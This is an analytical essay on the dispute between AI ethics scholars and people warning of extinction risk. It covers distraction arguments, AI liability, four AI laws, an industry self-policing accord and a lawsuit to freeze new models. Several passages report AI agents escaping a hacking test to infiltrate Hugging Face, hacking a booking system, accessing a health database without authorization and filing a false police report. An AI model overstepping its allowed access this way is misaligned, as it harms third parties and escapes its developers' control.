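Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts. Their version has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to steer discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future systems.
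2. If talk of existential risk does these things, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

The argument is valid, so the dispute is over whether its premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and for much of the alarm. Executives had political influence long before anyone discussed AI and extinction, and tobacco and energy executives used theirs to play down dangers. Politicians have also kept working on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk.

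They reject the second premise because attention is not always zero-sum. A rule that makes companies test their current systems may also lead them to find early signs of something worse. They concede that "some" distraction is possible. For example, people worried about bias may want to spend money on cleaning training data, which people worried about extinction may think useless.

Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so one of the paper's seven authors has an institutional stake in the answer. The reasoning is easy to check and mostly holds up, but it mainly shows that nobody has demonstrated that extinction warnings distract from present harms, which is weaker than showing that they don't. Some of the evidence is also out of date. The paper supports its claim that companies don't steer discussion toward future risks by noting that Google's chief executive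 called his company's biased AI images "unacceptable" in 2024. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of several AI companies were warning of catastrophe and calling for a slower pace.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that extinction warnings are sincere. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He adds that the leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence about motives, but it does not settle whether the warnings distract from present harms, because sincere warnings take up as much news coverage as cynical ones.

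Extinction warnings can also have the opposite effect. In *The Other AIs*, Houser (2026) regards the latest alarm as hype that benefits the industry, but acknowledges that it has more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation.

Much of this dispute is about how likely a catastrophe is, because moving an engineer from work on hiring tools to work on biological weapons risks makes sense if the danger is large but is a distraction if it is imaginary. The philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. Commercial aviation has perhaps one serious accident per 10 million flights, and in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) Price treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

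One objection to Price's rule is that anyone could use it to block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His rule makes it hard to justify ignoring the danger altogether, but it does not settle how a government should divide a budget. Price wants regulators to deal with both kinds of risk.

### Present harms as a cause of larger ones

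Dori-Hacohen, whose work the pause letter cited, had already proposed a connection between present harms and extinction risk. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued that AI's present effects can be "existential risk factors". A risk factor may not be able to destroy humanity's future by itself, but it makes such a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond. War between great powers is the usual example.

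They describe two groups of effects. The first is on who has power. States race each other to develop AI and cut corners on safety, companies grow too large for governments to control easily, and surveillance gives governments more power over citizens. The second is on the information that societies need when they face a crisis. None of these effects requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.

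The proposed link between present harms and extinction is a hypothesis. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace plausible routes without estimating how likely they are, and they mostly set aside how AI might reduce the same dangers. The link is also easier to see for some harms than for others. Facial recognition could help a dictatorship last, whereas underpaying a labeler in Nairobi is wrong but has no obvious connection with extinction.

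People can also support both causes without any such link. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns against developing superintelligent AI, told Canadian members of parliament that it should not be "one or the other", and that existing law should make companies liable for current harms, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

### Whether powerful AI is imaginary

If the systems people fear were a fantasy, the case for prioritizing present harms would not depend on showing that extinction warnings distract from them. Gebru still argues that they are a fantasy. "Magical machine gods don't exist", she said in an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. Hanna and Bender (2025) argued in *The Myth of AGI* that AGI lacks a precise meaning and does not refer to "any particular imminent technology".

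Some AI ethics scholars rightly point out that definitions of AGI vary, often to suit whoever is selling it. But AI can now be powerful without being general. In late 2026, the best systems prove mathematical results that specialists had failed to prove for decades. They often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also use websites and accounts on their users' behalf and can break into computer networks.

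AI systems have now produced long, correct and original proofs, which makes several claims AI ethics scholars made between 2021 and 2023 out of date. "Haphazardly stitching together" words poorly describes what such a system does. Bender's 2023 remark that nobody should expect a system to learn what is not in its training data also holds up poorly, since the new proofs were not in the data. The DAIR statement's dismissal of powerful AI as fantasy can no longer support the view that future dangers are negligible.

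Whether these systems understand anything is a separate question from how well they perform. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what people can observe a system doing and claims about a mind behind it. Better performance does not settle whether there is such a mind. But performance is what matters for safety, because a program that gets into a hospital's network does the same damage whether or not it understands what it is doing.

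Documented incidents now also support worries about loss of control. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had acted against a real software project. The same year, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and infiltrated Hugging Face, the company Mitchell had joined after Google, according to Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). These incidents were nowhere near an extinction, but they show that AI agents sometimes exceed the limits their developers set, an early step in the scenarios people fear.

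Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Amanpour and Company that the story of "rogue" machines was a distraction from the real problem. Gebru made a similar point in October 2026, when she told the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) that companies must not use a model being "out of control" as an excuse to escape liability. In a Democracy Now! interview earlier that month, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, she accused technology leaders of marketing their products as superintelligent, and lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody would hold them "liable through existing laws".

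The case for accountability does not depend on her low opinion of the technology. A company should answer for the harm its product does, whether the product is unreliable software or an agent capable of hacking. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives a small example from Australia, where a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else, and how much it understood about fitness classes does not affect who is responsible for that.

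Lawyers still disagree about how far the liability should go. Companies might have to pay for any harm their agents cause, or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented, and a court may have to divide responsibility among several firms. Under the narrower rule, liability depends largely on whether a company could have foreseen the harm. A company will find it hard to deny this if its chief executive has publicly warned that AI may escape human control. The people Gebru wants to protect could therefore use the warnings she objects to as evidence in court.

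## What has led lawmakers to act: present harms, warnings or disasters

Courts usually hold a company liable only after someone has been hurt. The AI ethics scholars also want governments to write rules in advance. On the wait-for-catastrophe view, governments will not and should not do this until a catastrophe has happened.

### The prediction and the policy

Elon Musk told US state governors in July 2017 that regulation normally comes after bad things happen and "there's a public outcry", and that even then it takes years. He deplored this and wanted AI to be an exception, because he thought regulation made in reaction to harm would come too late. The history of other industries gives his account some support. In 1937 a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required drug companies to show that new medicines were safe.

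Michael Schwarz, then Microsoft's chief economist, said at a World Economic Forum event in May 2023 that governments should not regulate AI until they see "meaningful harm that is actually happening, not imaginary scenarios". He compared AI with cars, pointing out that governments began to require driving licenses only after many people had died in accidents.

Gebru and her co-authors had in effect answered Schwarz five weeks earlier, in the DAIR statement. His threshold for regulation was far below a catastrophe, and the wrongful arrests in Detroit and elsewhere seem to meet it. Anyone who accepts those cases and still wants to wait has to say how much more harm would justify regulation.

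A better argument for waiting is that early rules can aim at the wrong thing. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act said almost nothing about general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add a chapter on them after ChatGPT appeared. But lawmakers can allow for that risk by writing rules that are easy to amend, so it is a weak reason to leave a known problem alone, such as police arresting people on the basis of a facial recognition match and a lineup.

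### Four laws

The prediction is easier to test, because legislatures have now passed several AI laws.

| Law | What prompted it | Main requirements | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US, 2025) | Sexual deepfakes of school students | No publishing of intimate images without consent; platforms remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | In force |
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | Concern about discrimination by software | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and the like | Replaced before it took effect; a narrower version starts in January 2027 |
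| EU AI Act (2024) | Concern about surveillance, discrimination and unsafe products; later, general-purpose models | Bans on a few uses; risk management, documentation and human oversight for high-risk uses | First bans in force since February 2025; main high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or later |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Warnings about catastrophic risk | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |

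The Take It Down Act has the clearest connection to present harms. In October 2023, classmates used "nudify" tools to turn two high school girls' social media photos into fake explicit images. The girls' families asked for a federal law at a hearing the next June (Miers, 2025, *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*). The president signed the Act on 19 May 2025, about 19 months after the incident. The criminal ban took effect at once, but platforms had a year to set up a way for people to request removal (Congressional Research Service, 2025, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*).

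Miers calls the images a serious harm and the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The worry is reasonable, because a platform that has two days to answer a complaint, and faces a fine only for wrongly leaving an image up, is likely to delete lawful images too.

The first big test came before the removal rule took effect. Around the turn of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, found that it would edit photographs of people, including children, to undress them or put them in bikinis. When the press objected, Musk said anyone who used Grok this way would "suffer consequences". Police have since arrested several people for making child abuse images with it, and others have sued xAI, according to Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn at the technology site Techdirt.

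The Take It Down Act was of limited use here. Its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or a sexual act, so a fake picture of someone in a bikini usually falls outside it. The act also covers only publishing and removal, so it does not ban companies from offering tools that make such images. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal rule, has warned 12 companies selling nudify tools that they face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation for allegedly giving victims no way to request removal.

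Minnesota went further and banned the technology itself. In July 2026 xAI sued to block the ban, arguing that it violates free speech. Masnick thinks the apps deserve contempt but expects the company to win because lawmakers drafted the ban far too broadly. European lawmakers also added a ban to the AI Act in 2026, covering AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

Colorado's law came closer to what the AI ethics scholars had asked for. It covered the kind of decision at issue in *Mobley* and put duties on the developers of such software and on the employers, lenders and landlords that use it. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it. They delayed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a version that relies on notices, explanations and human review instead of a general duty to prevent discrimination.

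The EU AI Act has had a similar history, except that its bans survived. Since February 2025 it has prohibited, among other things, social scoring, the bulk scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and software that infers employees' emotions at work. Its broader duties cover hiring, credit, policing and other high-risk uses. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and businesses complained about the cost.

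California's SB 53 is the best evidence against the prediction. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of several listed ways, such as by helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. No harm from AI had come close to that scale when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025. He acted on expert warnings, a year after vetoing a tougher bill.

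So the prediction is false if it means that no binding rule will come before a disaster. A weaker version, that strict limits will come only after a disaster, is still plausible because California has not imposed any. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to describe their own precautions and follow what they have published. It doesn't specify which risks are too great to take.

Alarming evidence does not reliably produce a law either. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the White House's main public response was a voluntary agreement. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that Congress had still not regulated the technology by mid-November, although the Democrats' election victory may change that.

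### What four cases can show

These laws suggest a rough pattern. Lawmakers responded to present harms with narrow rules about intimate images, delayed or weakened broad rules against discrimination, and passed a fairly light law in California in response to warnings alone. This pattern would disappoint the AI ethics scholars, because the problems they have documented most thoroughly fall under the broad rules, and none of the four laws protects data workers.

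But four chosen cases cannot show that the type of evidence caused the result. All four are laws that passed, and a fair comparison would also include bills that failed, such as the one Newsom vetoed.

The laws also differ in cost and in how many opponents they faced, which may matter more than what prompted them. SB 53's duties fall on a handful of very large developers. Colorado's law fell on thousands of employers, banks, landlords and hospitals, each with a reason to lobby for delay. The Take It Down Act covers fake nude pictures of schoolgirls, which hardly anyone wanted to defend. If cost and the number of opponents explain the outcomes, a narrow rule about hiring software might pass as easily as the Take It Down Act did. To find out, a researcher would need to collect AI bills from many legislatures, including those that failed, and record what prompted each one, whom it would bind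 and what it would cost them.

Motives are also hard to separate. European lawmakers were thinking about discrimination, product safety and economic competition at once, and by the end some were thinking about catastrophic risk. A single entry in a table greatly oversimplifies their motives.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Gebru explains weak rules differently. In October 2026 she told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when the companies to be regulated shape the rules to suit themselves.

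She was speaking after a month in which the heads of leading AI companies had backed slower development. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to its rival Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Altman and Musk agreed. Within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, a position that *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) called "safety over growth".

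Amodei's plan had voluntary and compulsory parts. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wanted government regulation, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported. He had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments were slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

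The companies got an accord, signed at the White House on 29 September. The signatories included Amodei, Musk, President Trump, the heads of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor assess them, and have a committee of its board read the auditor's reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

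This supports part of Gebru's charge, because the companies to be regulated helped choose the standards and nobody can fine them for breaking a moral obligation. It is much weaker evidence that warnings of extinction were a trick to obtain such standards. Trump promised the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology, so he had his own reasons for avoiding binding rules. Amodei had publicly asked for more regulation than he got.

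In her November interview with Duran, Gebru said the executives' warnings carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if good people like them control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She linked the warnings to the companies' plans to sell shares to the public and win defense contracts, but she also said executives were using the danger as an excuse *not* to sell shares. OpenAI had put off its share sale, while Anthropic was going ahead with its own. Her account of the executives' motives is hard to test because it fits both decisions.

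The history of SB 53 supports her better. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the tougher bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. SB 53 left out that power and required several things the large labs already did voluntarily, and Anthropic endorsed it. The law still protects whistleblowers and carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so it goes beyond what the companies would have done anyway. But they evidently had a lot of influence over how far it went.

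A joint slowdown is also risky because competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of illegally agreeing to slow development at the expense of paying subscribers (Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Some in the industry wanted an exemption from antitrust law, though Altman said OpenAI could start on safety without one. Limits set by a public body would avoid much of this problem because the companies would not be making the agreement among themselves.

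### Who else issues warnings

Many people besides executives warn about extinction. More than 1,200 employees of AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July appeal to Washington. But the list is hardly independent of the industry, since Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it and many lab employees own shares in their companies (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Coxon is a better example of an independent critic because he gave up his job. Bengio and Russell, who advised on the pause letter, are academics.

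Many of these people also want rules the companies would dislike. FLI was willing to support a government moratorium in 2023, and Miotti wants a ban on superintelligent AI as well as liability. Somebody trying to protect the industry from regulation would be unlikely to campaign for a moratorium or a ban.

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction is convenient for the executives whether or not they are sincere, and that it came just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. That opposition may explain the timing, but Coxon's resignation and the summer's hacking incidents explain it at least as well.

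It is more useful to judge people's proposals than their motives. A rule that outsiders enforce with penalties costs a company money even if its chief executive proposed it for selfish reasons, whereas a promise that the company enforces on itself may cost it nothing, even if the chief executive is frightened. By that standard, the September accord deserves the AI ethics scholars' suspicion, but much of what people who fear extinction are asking for does not.

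### Liability under existing law

Gebru instead proposes holding the companies liable under existing laws. This has an advantage over new legislation because there is no bill for lobbyists to weaken. Courts have started to apply existing laws to AI, as in the *Mobley* and Osorio cases.

Her demand has also won unexpected allies. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, objected to rewarding AI companies with an antitrust exemption and wanted to make them liable for "whatever bad stuff their bots do". The investor Joe Lonsdale also supports liability, but presents it as a reason not to regulate. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but says the argument against regulation "simply doesn't follow".

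Marcus is right about this. Liability works best when a victim knows what happened, can prove who caused it, and can collect enough money to cover the loss. A rejected job applicant often can't find out what happened or prove who caused it, because the employer and the software company hold the data. Disclosure rules like those Gebru and Mitchell proposed would therefore make lawsuits more effective. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so people who fear it need rules that apply beforehand.

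Relying on liability without regulation also amounts to waiting for a catastrophe, because companies are free to take risks and courts usually assess the damage only after someone has been harmed. An exception is an injunction, a court order to stop doing something, which a judge can sometimes grant before the worst has happened.

### The Public Citizen lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court for an injunction to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They come from consumer protection, online safety and AI policy, fields whose advocates have often worked separately.

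They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, a broad consumer statute that lets courts order a business to stop unlawful or unfair practices. Swenson reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. They also say the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work. That claim matters because private plaintiffs can use the statute only if they have lost money or property, and California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organization's diverted staff time can count.

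In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups begin with what AI agents have already done. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, they list unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library. These are present harms, but they are small compared with an order that would freeze much of an industry.

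The plaintiffs rely on warnings of catastrophe to close that gap. They quote Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but "there will be great companies created" in the meantime, though a remark that old is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

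Anthropic's share-sale documents are more useful to them. The company warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. Lawyers list every danger they can think of in such documents, but a company that has given investors this warning will find it awkward to tell a judge that the danger is imaginary.

Even so, the plaintiffs have a hard case to make. A judge would have to accept forecasts that experts disagree on, and decide that a state court is the right body to halt a technology Congress has chosen not to regulate. The court could instead order a narrower remedy, such as stricter containment of agents during tests, which would address the incidents that have already happened.

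Gebru thinks the executives are wrong about superintelligence, whereas the plaintiffs write that "unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong". But the plaintiffs are much closer to her on the law, since they also think AI companies are already breaking rules that apply to every other business.
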